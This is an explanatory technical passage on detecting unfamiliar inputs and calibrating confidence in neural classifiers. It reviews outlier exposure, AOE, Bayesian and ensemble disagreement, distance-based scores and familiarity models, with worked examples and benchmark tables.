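The smaller square has 16% of the area of the large one, so only about 16 of the scattered outliers would have landed in it. Lee and colleagues expect that scattering enough points over the large square would work too, but the space of possible images is far too large to fill. They explain the second result by saying that low confidence around the edge of the familiar data spreads outward. But if the network uses ReLUs, the theorem by Hein and colleagues still applies, and confidence can rise again far outside the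 square.

Experiments with photographs show what happens when the outliers cover too few kinds of unfamiliar input. Lee and colleagues trained one network on house numbers with CIFAR-10 images as outliers, and another on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as outliers. The table shows FPR95, with confidence as the score.

| Familiar data | Unfamiliar test images | Ordinary training | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|
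| House numbers | CIFAR-10 (used as outliers) | 52.6% | 0.1% |
| House numbers | Tiny ImageNet | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | Scenes | 53.7% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers (used as outliers) | 86.3% | 0.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 86.4% | 90.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Scenes | 86.0% | 89.5% |

The house-number network rejected almost everything unfamiliar when trained with varied photographs as outliers. The CIFAR-10 network learned to reject house numbers but became slightly worse on other photographs. A developer who tested the CIFAR-10 network only on new house numbers would have concluded that the training had worked.

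Noise is also a poor choice of outlier. Lee and colleagues found real images more useful, and Bitterwolf and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. They prove that an ideal network trained to tell familiar photographs from uniform noise ranks inputs by how dense the familiar data are around them. They see no reason to expect this training to teach the network much about photographs of other classes.

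Lee and colleagues generated their outliers during training. They used a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and a second is trained to tell them from real ones. They added a term that rewards the first network for producing images on which the classifier's output is close to uniform. The images therefore have to look roughly like the training data without clearly belonging to any class, which should place them near the edge of the familiar data. For the CIFAR-10 network, this reduced FPR95 on scenes from 86.0% to 60.9% without any outside photographs as outliers. The result is probably optimistic, because they tuned the penalty weight and other settings on 1,000 images from each unfamiliar dataset and reported the best test result.

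### Outlier exposure

*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2019) used a large and varied collection of real images instead. For classifiers, outlier exposure usually means applying the confidence loss to such a collection, often while fine-tuning a trained network. The standard collection for small images was 80 Million Tiny Images, but its creators withdrew it because it contained offensive material. More recent work uses alternatives such as OpenImages or leftover classes from ImageNet.

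*AOE* (Wan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested outlier exposure on the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark with a standard 18-layer network. The outliers were other Tiny ImageNet categories for the two CIFAR datasets, and the remaining 800 ImageNet classes for a 200-class version of ImageNet.

| Familiar data | Near FPR95, ordinary → exposure | Far FPR95, ordinary → exposure | Accuracy, ordinary → exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
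| CIFAR-10 | 48.2% → 19.8% | 31.7% → 13.1% | 95.1% → 94.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 54.8% → 30.7% | 58.7% → 54.8% | 77.3% → 76.8% |
| ImageNet-200 | 54.8% → 52.6% | 35.4% → 35.2% | 86.4% → 85.8% |

Outlier exposure lowered accuracy by about half a percentage point on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-200. The benefit was large on CIFAR-10 but very small on ImageNet-200, where the far AUROC fell from 90.1% to 88.2%. LogitNorm, which normalises the logits during training and needs no outliers, had a far FPR95 of 25.3% on ImageNet-200.

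The near result for CIFAR-100 also looks better than it should. It averages the results on two test sets, Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10. The network accepted only 0.2% of the Tiny ImageNet images but 61.3% of the CIFAR-10 images. The training outliers also came from Tiny ImageNet, though from different categories, so the network had probably learned to recognise the source. Test outliers should therefore come from a different collection than the training outliers, as well as from different categories.

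### Other ways to use the same outliers

A developer who has outliers doesn't have to train toward the uniform distribution. Bitterwolf and colleagues compared four methods using the same network design and the same outliers from OpenImages:

- **Uniform target.** This is outlier exposure with the confidence loss.
- **Background class.** The network has an extra "none of these" output.
- **Shared discriminator.** The network has an extra output that separately estimates the probability that the input is familiar. It shares every layer except the last with the classifier.
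- **Energy training.** The loss raises the energy score on familiar photographs and lowers it on outliers, without setting a target for the class probabilities of outliers.

The table shows FPR95. The averages cover seven unfamiliar test sets for CIFAR-10 and six for CIFAR-100. For the background class and the shared discriminator, the score combines the largest class probability with the probability that the input is familiar.

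| Training | CIFAR-10, average | CIFAR-100, average | CIFAR-100 model on CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.0% | 67.6% | 80.6% | 77.2% |
| Uniform target | 15.2% | 35.0% | 84.6% | 77.2% |
| Background class | 16.5% | 33.3% | 84.5% | 77.6% |
| Shared discriminator | 16.0% | 33.0% | 82.7% | 77.4% |
| Energy training | 18.6% | 35.9% | 92.8% | 73.5% |

The four methods have similar averages, and Bitterwolf and colleagues conclude that none of them is clearly best. They trained the first three on the same schedule. For energy training, they fine-tuned an ordinary network for only ten epochs (passes through the data), so that method's slightly worse results may partly reflect the shorter training.

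Whether training included outliers mattered far more than how the loss used them, but nearly all of the improvement came from easy test sets. All four methods rejected almost every classroom scene and noise image. On the hardest test set, CIFAR-10, whose images are much closer to CIFAR-100, all four did worse than ordinary training.

The choice of method matters more when the aim is near-random output. Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ideal energy training leaves the class probabilities the same as an ordinary classifier's and puts the information about familiarity into the energy score. Suppose a network is trained to give energy scores of 20 to familiar photographs and 5 to outliers. If it gives an apple a logit of 5 for dog and 0 for each of the other nine classes, the apple's energy score is 5.1, close to the target, and the network's confidence that it is a dog is 0.94. The energy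 score correctly marks the apple as unfamiliar, but anyone who reads only the confidence will take it for a dog.

The shared discriminator's extra output can also learn from unlabelled familiar photographs, which helps when labels are scarce. When only 10% of the familiar training images had labels, the shared discriminator worked better than outlier exposure.

### Outliers mixed with familiar photographs

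Checking that a collection contains no familiar objects is slow, and photographs uploaded by users usually include both familiar and unfamiliar objects. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023) propose using such a mixture without sorting it in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*. They train a network normally, then fine-tune it on the labelled photographs while pushing its output on every image in the mixture toward a uniform distribution. The loss term for the mixture has a weight λ of 0.5.

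The mixture includes dogs, so the method seems to lower confidence on exactly the photographs where it should be high. It does lower it, but the labelled dogs in the training set pull in the other direction. If the same photograph is subject to both losses, with weights of 1 and λ, the best output is a weighted average of its label distribution *q* and the uniform distribution *u*:

$$\frac{q+\lambda u}{1+\lambda}$$

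With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the model's best confidence on a clear photograph of a dog is (1 + 0.05)/1.5 = 0.70. An apple appears only in the mixture, so the model is trained only toward a uniform output on it, and the best output is 0.1 for every class. Any confidence threshold between 0.1 and 0.7 separates the dog from the apple.

The pull on familiar photographs is weaker when they make up less of the mixture. If their share is *a*, and each loss is an average over its own set, λa replaces λ in the formula:

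| Share of the mixture that is familiar | Best confidence on a clear dog | Best confidence on an apple |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Familiar images in the mixture therefore needn't harm detection, but they do harm calibration. A network that is nearly always right about clear photographs of dogs should have a confidence higher than 0.82 on them. Choi and colleagues accept this because they want a model that abstains when it should, and an underconfident model can still do that if the threshold is set for its lower confidence. A developer who needs accurate probabilities has to correct them afterwards.

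The proof requires the mixture to contain unfamiliar images like those the model will be given later. Each familiar image in the mixture must also be in the labelled training set, though the result extends to new images close enough to one covered by the proof. Every familiar image must have only one right label, familiar and unfamiliar images must not overlap, and training must get close to the lowest possible loss. A cartoon of a dog in the mixture breaks the second condition if all the labelled images are photographs. With no labelled cartoons to raise its confidence again, the network may learn to treat the cartoon like an apple.

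The method reduced FPR95 compared with outlier exposure, from 6.6% to 1.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 59.4% to 2.6% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy fell from 94.7% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.7% to 71.2% on CIFAR-100. The new method had an advantage in this comparison because its mixtures contained images from the same unfamiliar datasets as the test, whereas outlier exposure used a general collection. Choi and colleagues note that the network needs separate fine-tuning for each new kind of test data.

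Near outliers were difficult even with this advantage. Choi and colleagues trained a network on half of the CIFAR-100 classes and put photographs from the other half in the mixture. Its AUROC was 74.3%, slightly below an ordinary network's 75.4%, and its accuracy fell from 78.3% to 71.8%. The same experiment went better on CIFAR-10, where AUROC rose from 75.7% to 81.2% and accuracy fell by less than one point.

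### The cost under covariate shift

Training against outliers can also make a model less accurate on familiar objects that look different from those in its training data. Li and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, found that outlier exposure cut a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under covariate shift by over 10%. A developer who tested only on ordinary photographs could easily miss such a loss. In Wan and colleagues' results, accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs fell by only 0.4 points.

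A plausible explanation is that the loss teaches the network to ignore some features that outliers and altered photographs have in common. If the outliers include many drawings, for example, the network may learn to give uniform output to anything that looks drawn. Developers can reduce this risk by adding labelled drawings of the ten classes to the familiar training data.

Choi and colleagues describe another option for this kind of shift. They lower the network's confidence on familiar validation photographs that it has classified wrongly, rather than on new classes, and then add the correctly classified validation photographs to the training set. On corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs, accuracy rose from 56.4% for the ordinary network to 59.4%. The area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which is higher when a model is most confident where it is right, rose from 70.1% to 77.5%.

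Most of that second gain came from the extra labelled data. Simply fine-tuning the network on the validation photographs with their correct labels raised the area to 75.4%. On clean photographs, this fine-tuning did better than the confidence loss.

### Whether the target should be uniform

Wan and colleagues argue that a uniform distribution is the wrong target for outliers. A school bus looks more like a truck than a cat, and a target of 0.1 for every class erases this resemblance. They call this "over-softening" and claim that it makes outliers harder to separate from familiar images.

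Their method, AOE (adaptive confidence outlier exposure), takes the network's own output on an outlier and softens it by dividing the logits by a temperature T. The softened output then becomes the target. Let *z* be the logits for an outlier. In the version that Wan and colleagues call joint training, the network's weights and T change together to minimise

$$L_{\text{CE}} + \alpha\Bigl[L\bigl(\text{softmax}(z/T),\,U\bigr) + L\bigl(\text{softmax}(z),\,\text{softmax}(z/T)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

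where L_CE is the usual cross-entropy on familiar photographs, L measures the difference between two distributions, and α is a weight. The first term in brackets pushes the softened output toward uniform, and the second pulls the actual output toward the softened one. An alternating version updates T first and then trains the network with T fixed. Both versions keep T between 1 and 10.

Suppose the network gives a school bus logits of 4 for truck, 3 for automobile and 0 for the other eight classes, so its confidence in truck is 0.66. With T = 2, the target is 0.37 for truck, 0.23 for automobile and 0.05 for each of the rest. The target is less confident than the original output but still favours vehicles.

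However, the resemblance doesn't last if training continues. Each time the network's output matches the target, halving the logits again lowers the target for truck, first to 0.21, then to 0.15, and so on toward 0.10. When T is above 1 and the logits are finite, softening leaves only the uniform output unchanged. AOE therefore also moves the output toward uniform, but more slowly, and training may stop before the output gets there.

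The theory also doesn't show that uniform targets are worse. Wan and colleagues define the separation margin as average confidence on familiar images minus average confidence on outliers. Uniform output has the lowest possible confidence, so if confidence on familiar images stays the same, uniform output on the outliers gives the largest possible margin.

Their argument relies on an upper bound for this margin. Let μ_in and μ_out be the average gaps between the two largest logits on familiar images and outliers, and let v² be the variance of the gap on outliers. The bound is

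$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu_{\text{in}}}} - g - \frac{g(1-g)}{2}v^2 + R, \qquad g=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\mu_{\text{out}}}}$$

where R collects the remaining approximation terms. According to Wan and colleagues, the term with v² shows that shrinking the gaps too far reduces separation. But when the output is uniform on every outlier, all the gaps are zero, so v² is zero too. With ten classes, the two middle terms then subtract only 0.10. If the gaps average 1 with a variance of 1, they subtract 0.32. Apart from R, the bound itself favours uniform output. An upper bound also says only how large the margin could be, so a higher bound wouldn't prove that a method separates the images better.

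Any advantage of AOE must therefore come from how the training generalizes to new images, which only experiments can show. The table gives the percentage-point reduction in FPR95 compared with outlier exposure.

| Familiar data and test sets | Joint training | Alternating training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 2.40 | 1.47 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 2.51 | 1.25 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 8.70 | 9.11 |

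Wan and colleagues' headline gains use the better result in each table row. On CIFAR-10, the gains were 2.40 points on near sets and 2.51 on far ones. They were 0.64 and 9.11 points on CIFAR-100, and 2.02 and 2.10 on ImageNet-200.

The large gain on CIFAR-100 comes mostly from house numbers, one of the four far test sets. With joint training, the share of house numbers accepted fell from 51.8% to 24.7%, while the other three sets improved by between 1.6 and 3.8 points. The house-number result varied widely between training runs, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points. The gain on the same far sets was also smaller with other network designs, at 1.26 points for a wider network and 2.13 for a third design.

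Another experiment by Wan and colleagues casts doubt on the explanation. When they gave the outliers random soft labels, which preserve no resemblance to anything, far FPR95 on CIFAR-100 still fell by 4.6 points, about half of AOE's gain. A fixed temperature of 4.5 lowered it by 8.5 points, although the results varied a lot between runs. Slightly irregular targets may help for some reason other than resemblance, perhaps by keeping the network from fitting the training outliers too closely.

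AOE adds little computation and may be worth trying, but these results don't weaken the case for uniform output on a new class. A school bus looks like a truck, but "truck" is still a wrong answer, so a model that assigns it a probability of 0.37 is more overconfident than one that assigns it 0.10.

### Guaranteed low confidence far from the data

Training a model on outliers doesn't guarantee that it will be near-random on inputs unlike those outliers. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2020) builds a guarantee into the model by calculating its output as the weighted average derived earlier, which combines the ordinary prediction with the uniform distribution. The weight on the ordinary prediction, p(in | x), comes from two separate density estimates, one for familiar images and one for outliers, each a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) curves.

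Whatever the neural network predicts, it can contribute at most p(in | x) to the confidence, so

$$\text{confidence} \le p(\text{in}\mid x) + \frac{1-p(\text{in}\mid x)}{K}$$

The curves for outliers are wider than those for familiar images, so the familiar density shrinks much faster than the outlier density far from the data. As a result, p(in | x) approaches 0 and confidence approaches 1/K. This removes the problem that Hein and colleagues found in ordinary ReLU networks.

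A one-dimensional example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, outliers follow one with the same centre and a standard deviation of 2, and both are equally common. With ten classes, confidence can't exceed 0.38 at a distance of 2 from the centre, 0.16 at 3 or 0.10 at 4.

Meinke and Hein can also calculate an upper limit on the model's confidence that holds for all inputs within a given distance of a chosen point. If the limit around a noise image is 0.15, no adversarial change within that distance can raise the confidence above 0.15. Ordinary outlier exposure doesn't guarantee any such limit, even when average confidence on noise is low.

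These guarantees depend on an image's distance from the training images, not on what it shows. A photograph of an apple can be as close to the training photographs as a new photograph of a dog. In that case, p(in | x) may be near 1, and the limit on confidence may be too high to be useful. The model then still relies on what it learned from the outliers it was trained on.

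## Recognising when low confidence does not mean unfamiliar

Even after training against outliers, a model can be confident about a new class and unsure about a familiar photograph. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that both errors follow from what a classifier learns. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits an input, and ordinary training does not prepare it to judge whether the input comes from outside the training distribution.

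### Unsure about familiar images, sure about unfamiliar ones

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of its thousand classes. A picture of a desk may include a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, but ImageNet gives it only one label. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find such images and tested five networks on them. The networks were much less certain about these images than about other familiar ones. The AUROC for separating these multi-object images from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside the thousand, was only about 0.6.

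This result, an AUROC of 0.6, is possible only because the networks' output on the unfamiliar images in ImageNet-OOD is far from near-random. If a network divides its probability equally among keyboard, mouse and monitor, its confidence is 0.33 and its entropy is 1.10. Near-random output over a thousand classes has a confidence of about 0.001 and an entropy of about 6.91, so the two would be easy to tell apart.

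Li and colleagues show the opposite error with a small network they trained to tell automobiles from trucks. It classified clear photographs of dogs as trucks, with almost the same confidence as on real trucks. The network had learned only what separates the two kinds of vehicle, and dogs evidently shared some of the features it associated with trucks.

Larger networks make similar mistakes. Li and colleagues tested ImageNet classifiers on the "Striped" class from Textures, a dataset of surface patterns, and found that confidence, entropy, the largest logit and the energy score all did about as well as chance at telling these images from familiar ones. They also measured FPR95, the share of unfamiliar images accepted when the threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Across 14 models and three unfamiliar datasets, it averaged 66.5% for confidence and above 60% for the other three scores.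 An uninformative score would give 95%, so these scores carry some information, but thresholds on them still accept most unfamiliar images.

The largest model did better than the older ones. With confidence as the score, ViT-G/14, a transformer pretrained on internet-scale data, accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD and 48% of Textures, compared with 77% and 66% for ResNet-50.

Li and colleagues also tested BART, a language model trained on Multi-NLI to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They used two other datasets as unfamiliar inputs. On SNLI, whose sentences come from image captions, FPR95 was at least 95% for every score. On QNLI, which consists of questions and sentences from Wikipedia, they report a figure above 92% in the text but values from 83% to 88% in the table.

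The SNLI result is weaker evidence than it looks. SNLI uses the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so its sentence pairs have right answers that the model can give. This is covariate shift, and confidence should fall only if accuracy does. Li and colleagues don't report BART's accuracy on SNLI, so the high FPR95 could reflect justified confidence. QNLI is a better test of new content because its task is to decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

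### Disagreement between models

Bayesian and ensemble researchers have a possible remedy. Instead of relying on one network, they compare the predictions of several plausible ones. A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, called the posterior once it takes the training data into account. A deep ensemble approximates this with several separately trained networks. The entropy of their average prediction splits into two parts:

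$$H\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p_\theta]\bigr)=\mathbb{E}_\theta\bigl[H(p_\theta)\bigr]+I(Y;\theta)$$

Here θ stands for one network's weights and p_θ for its class probabilities. The first term on the right is the average uncertainty within each network. The second is the mutual information between the label and the weights, which measures how much the networks disagree.

Suppose two networks both give a blurred photo of an animal a probability of 0.5 for cat and 0.5 for dog. Their average prediction has an entropy of 0.69 nats, all of it from the uncertainty in each network's own prediction. If one network instead gives cat a probability of 1 and the other gives dog a probability of 1, the average prediction has the same entropy, but all of it comes from disagreement between the networks. If networks agree on familiar inputs and disagree on unfamiliar ones, measuring their disagreement can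 help distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues object that this disagreement fades as familiar data accumulate. More training examples rule out more settings of the weights, so the posterior contracts around one network. The remaining networks then agree on apples too, although none was trained on them. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) illustrates the extreme case with a thought experiment in which only two functions are possible and they differ at every input. Once the training data show which function is correct, no disagreement remains at any input.

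To demonstrate contraction, Li and colleagues took the features of an ImageNet network and trained a new last layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. They estimated the posterior with a Laplace approximation, which places a bell-shaped distribution around the trained weights. As they added training data, the distribution narrowed and detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single network with fixed weights.

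The method comes from Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*. They study two-class networks and approximate the averaged confidence as

$$\text{confidence}\approx\sigma\!\left(\frac{|\mu^\top\phi|}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}}\right),\qquad \sigma(a)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

where φ is the input's features, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the last layer's weights. When the features grow, the numerator and denominator grow together. Confidence therefore levels off below 1, whereas an ordinary ReLU network's confidence approaches 1. The approximation also leaves the boundary between the two classes where it was, so accuracy doesn't change.

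The limit depends on the width of the posterior. Take a single feature whose weight has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation *s*, and suppose that *s* falls with the square root of the number of training examples:

| Training examples | *s* | Highest confidence far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| *n* | 1 | 0.83 |
| 4*n* | 0.5 | 0.96 |
| 16*n* | 0.25 | 0.998 |

The guarantee still holds in the last row, but in practice it no longer prevents overconfidence. A developer can widen the posterior by assuming a broader distribution of weights before training, but Kristiadi and colleagues warn that this also makes the network underconfident on familiar inputs.

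### What contraction does and doesn't prove

Contraction on familiar inputs need not remove uncertainty elsewhere. Young (2026) proves this with a small example in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*. All training inputs are at X = 0, where the labels are random coin flips. A separate hidden coin decides the label at X = 1. The training data contain no information about the hidden coin, so the uncertainty at X = 1 stays at ln 2, or about 0.69, however many examples are added at X = 0. One labelled example at X = 1 removes it.

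The argument that the posterior collapses with enough familiar data therefore assumes that those data determine every relevant weight. This is plausible for Li and colleagues' three-class layer on fixed features, but less so for a whole network, where many settings of the weights can fit the same photographs.

Whether disagreement survives away from the data depends on the prior, the assumptions about likely functions before training. D'Angelo and Henning give the example of a Gaussian process, which places a probability distribution directly over functions. One common version assumes that the function's values at two inputs have a correlation of

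$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2l^2}\right)$$

where *l* sets how quickly the correlation fades. If the starting variance is 1, an exact observation at one point lowers the variance at distance *d* to 1 − exp(−d²/l²). The variance is 0 at the point itself, 0.63 at a distance of *l* and 0.98 at 2*l*. Repeating the observation at the same point doesn't reduce these values further.

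D'Angelo and Henning found that the priors implied by common network designs lack this property. Even with exact Bayesian inference in infinitely wide networks, uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training inputs. They also describe a trade-off in which a prior that generalizes well lets the network apply conclusions from familiar inputs to new ones, which reduces uncertainty where the developer may want it to remain high.

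Disagreement between ensemble members can also be a poor measure of uncertainty in practice. Young shows that when training leads every member to the same best predictor, disagreement falls to zero even where the true uncertainty is positive. When the members instead fit a fixed training set exactly, their disagreement in Young's theoretical model is α² times the squared length of the part of the input that the training data leave unconstrained. Here α is the scale of the random starting weights, so doubling it quadruples the disagreement without adding any information.

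This makes the size of the disagreement arbitrary, but not necessarily its ranking of inputs. Within one ensemble, α² multiplies the disagreement on every input equally, so AUROC stays the same. An ensemble could still detect some unfamiliar inputs even if the size of its disagreement doesn't measure uncertainty.

Ensemble members can also be too similar. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) reports that ensembled networks for graph data barely disagreed with each other, even under covariate shift that increased their errors. There, ensembling improved log loss by less than 3%. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) reports that random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, disagreed less with each other when they had more trees, because each forest had already averaged away much of the variation between its trees. The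 paper argues that large neural networks may contain similar implicit ensembles.

Another approach is to look for plausible alternatives to one trained network. In *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026) add a constant *t* to one class's logit on every training input. They find how far they can raise or lower *t* before the training data become too unlikely, and use the two limits to give each class a range of probabilities. Their method needs no retraining and makes such ranges practical for large models.

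However, the version that they use in their experiments can't separate inputs with identical class probabilities. Adding *t* to the logit of class *k* changes its probability from p_k to

$$\frac{p_k e^t}{1-p_k+p_k e^t}$$

The result depends only on the original probability and on *t*, whose limits are the same for every input. With limits of −0.5 and 0.5, a probability of 0.99 gets a range from 0.984 to 0.994, whether the photograph shows a dog or an apple. Ranking inputs by their ranges can give a different order from ranking them by plain confidence, but the ranges add no information about where an input came from.

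### Using the level of the logits

The energy score, introduced earlier, does use information that the probabilities lack. It equals the largest logit minus the logarithm of the confidence:

$$S(x)=z_{\max}-\ln p_{\max}$$

If a blurred image of an animal and an unfamiliar input have the same class probabilities but the unfamiliar input has lower logits, a threshold on the energy score can accept the first and reject the second.

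This works only if unfamiliar inputs have lower logits, which ordinary training doesn't ensure. Adding the same constant to every logit for an input leaves its cross-entropy unchanged, so the loss doesn't directly control the overall level of the logits. If a striped surface gets a logit of 9 for zebra, its energy score is at least 9, and a detector will accept it as familiar. Training on outliers can lower their scores, with the limits described in the last section.

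### Measuring distance in feature space

The Mahalanobis score, one of the distance methods mentioned earlier, is

$$S(x)=-\min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(e(x)-\mu_c)$$

where e(x) is the input's feature vector, μ_c is the average for class *c*, and Σ is the covariance of the features. The developer estimates the averages and covariance from the training photographs and sets the threshold as for any other score. Dividing by the covariance makes a given difference count for more in directions where familiar features vary little. For two uncorrelated features with variances of 4 and 1, moving 4 units from the class average gives a squared distance of 4 in the first direction and 16 in the second.

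The score fails when the network hasn't learned features that distinguish the new class from the known ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then used Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.54, barely above chance. The features for dogs almost completely overlapped with those for cats, because telling the three known classes apart didn't require features that separate dogs from cats.

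Irrelevant features can obscure useful ones. Li and colleagues repeated the Mahalanobis calculation using only the main directions of variation in the combined familiar and unfamiliar features, and chose how many to keep based on the detection results. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average. The directions that worked best for one unfamiliar dataset worsened results on others, so a developer who doesn't know which unfamiliar inputs will arrive can't make this choice in advance.

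Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap with different features, which record how a network's internal values change when parts of it are switched off. Across 19 settings, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs separated the two with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00. No detector fitted only to familiar inputs closed the gap.

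Li and colleagues use a similar classifier to estimate the lowest error any feature-based detector could reach. On ImageNet-OOD, the estimate is over 5% even for ViT-G/14, the largest model. Their classifier is linear, so a more flexible one might find differences it misses, and the true minimum could be lower. Combining distance with confidence helped some models on Textures but gave no clear advantage on the other datasets.

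### Teaching the model a "none of these" class

An extra "none of these" class gives the model a correct answer for unfamiliar inputs, but how well it detects them depends on the examples used to train it. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class, and tested it on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes. The extra class worked for bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

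A developer would normally use far more than two kinds of outlier. With the larger, more varied collection described in the last section, the extra class did much better on average than ordinary training, but it too failed on the test set that most resembled the known classes.

### Estimating familiarity separately

A developer can instead build a second model to estimate how familiar an input is. A natural choice is a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training images and can estimate the density p(x) of a new image. Li and colleagues point out that the probability that an input is unfamiliar also depends on what unfamiliar inputs look like, so low density alone doesn't make that probability high.

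In their one-dimensional example, familiar inputs follow a normal distribution centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones follow a normal distribution centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A density model centred correctly on 0 ranks inputs by how close they are to 0, which gives an AUROC of 0.86. A model centred far to the left fits the familiar data very poorly, but it ranks inputs by how far left they are and gets an AUROC of 0.92. It would do badly if the unfamiliar inputs were on the left.

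Real generative models can fail as well. Li and colleagues tested a diffusion model (an image generator that learns to remove noise) trained on ImageNet. It often reconstructed noisy pictures of textures accurately despite never having trained on them, and it failed badly at detecting them as unfamiliar.

A familiarity estimate is more useful in combination with the class probabilities. *Unified uncertainty calibration*, the method by Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz described earlier, adds an extra logit computed from a familiarity score:

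$$p^*(x)=\text{softmax}\bigl(z_1,\ldots,z_K,\;g(u(x))\bigr)$$

Here u(x) measures how unusual the input is, and *g* is a fitted function that puts u(x) on the same scale as the temperature-scaled class logits. The model outputs "none of these" when g(u(x)) is larger than every scaled logit.

Suppose a photograph has logits of 4 for dog, 3 for cat and 0 for each of the other eight classes. Adding a logit of 6 for "none of these" gives that option a probability of 0.83 and lowers the probability of dog from 0.66 to 0.11. A strange but recognisable photograph of a dog might have a logit of 8 for dog, 0 for each of the other nine classes and the same 6 for "none of these". The probabilities are then 0.88 for dog and 0.12 for "none of these", whereas a simple threshold on the unusualness score could reject the photograph.

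An apple with the same logits would also get 0.88 for dog. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz call this combination of high class logits and little supporting data the "Dunning-Kruger" region. Their method can do worse there than a threshold that rejects every unusual input.

In their ImageNet experiments, the combined method usually improved slightly on such a threshold. The table shows each rule's calibration error and the percentage of unfamiliar images it assigned to a known class, with the largest logit as the familiarity score.

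| Unfamiliar images | Wrongly accepted, threshold → combined | ECE, threshold → combined |
|---|---|---|
| NINCO (near) | 77.2% → 75.0% | 40.3% → 37.0% |
| SSB-Hard (near) | 84.8% → 83.1% | 51.8% → 49.4% |
| iNaturalist (far) | 51.8% → 48.3% | 22.6% → 17.3% |

The choice of score mattered much more than the way of combining it. With Mahalanobis distance, the threshold wrongly accepted only 30.8% of NINCO images. But its error on new familiar images was 34.1%, compared with 24.9% on the validation images used to set it, so it was probably rejecting too many familiar images. Under covariate shift, the combined method sometimes made results worse. With nearest-neighbour distance, it raised calibration error on artistic versions of ImageNet classes from 54.5% to 57.4%.

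Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz suggest building the familiarity estimate from scratch, since a classifier tends to discard information that doesn't help it choose among its classes. A separate model can keep the information that distinguishes cats from dogs, even if the classifier only had to separate cats from trucks. No model can keep every distinction that might matter, so the developer still has to test the separate model on the kinds of new input that seem likely.

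### How far the criticism goes

Li and colleagues conclude that using classifiers trained only on familiar data as detectors is fundamentally flawed. Their experiments strongly support a narrower claim, that such training gives a network no reason to be near-random on a new class and that low confidence alone can't identify one. Confidence can still be useful. It separated familiar from unfamiliar images fairly well in the CIFAR-10 tests described earlier, and Li and colleagues find that larger models and broader pretraining usually help.

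They also don't make confident output on unfamiliar inputs acceptable. A model that calls a dog a truck with 0.99 confidence will act on a wrong answer, even if nobody meant to use its confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs. Near-random output would make it abstain under the earlier rewards of +1 and −4.

The reason for low confidence often doesn't affect whether a model should abstain. With a confidence of 0.33, it should abstain under those rewards whether the image shows several known objects or none, but the remedy depends on the reason. A sharper photograph may show whether a blurred animal is a cat or a dog. Recognising an apple requires a new class, and recognising a cartoon requires labelled cartoons in the training set.

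### Symptoms and likely causes

Before attributing a poor detection result to the model, a developer should check the test. Balachandran tested a detector on a set of documents and measured an AUROC of 0.326, far below chance. The test counted memos as unfamiliar, but the model had trained on memos. After Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911.

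Balachandran proposes a check for this mistake that doesn't require retraining the network. If a simple classifier trained with labels separates the familiar and "unfamiliar" sets almost perfectly, but the best detector without labels has an AUROC below 0.65, the "unfamiliar" class may have been in the training data. In controlled tests on image classifiers, the check found 18 of 20 such mistakes and raised one false alarm in 32 clean cases. It also flagged the standard CIFAR-100 versus CIFAR-10 test, which is difficult but contains no such mistake.

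| Symptom | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence, with most of the probability on two or three classes | An ambiguous image, or one that shows several known objects | Look at the leading classes, and ask for a better image or allow several labels |
| Low confidence on nearly everything, including familiar photographs | Badly scaled scores or too strong a penalty on outliers | Check calibration on familiar photographs first |
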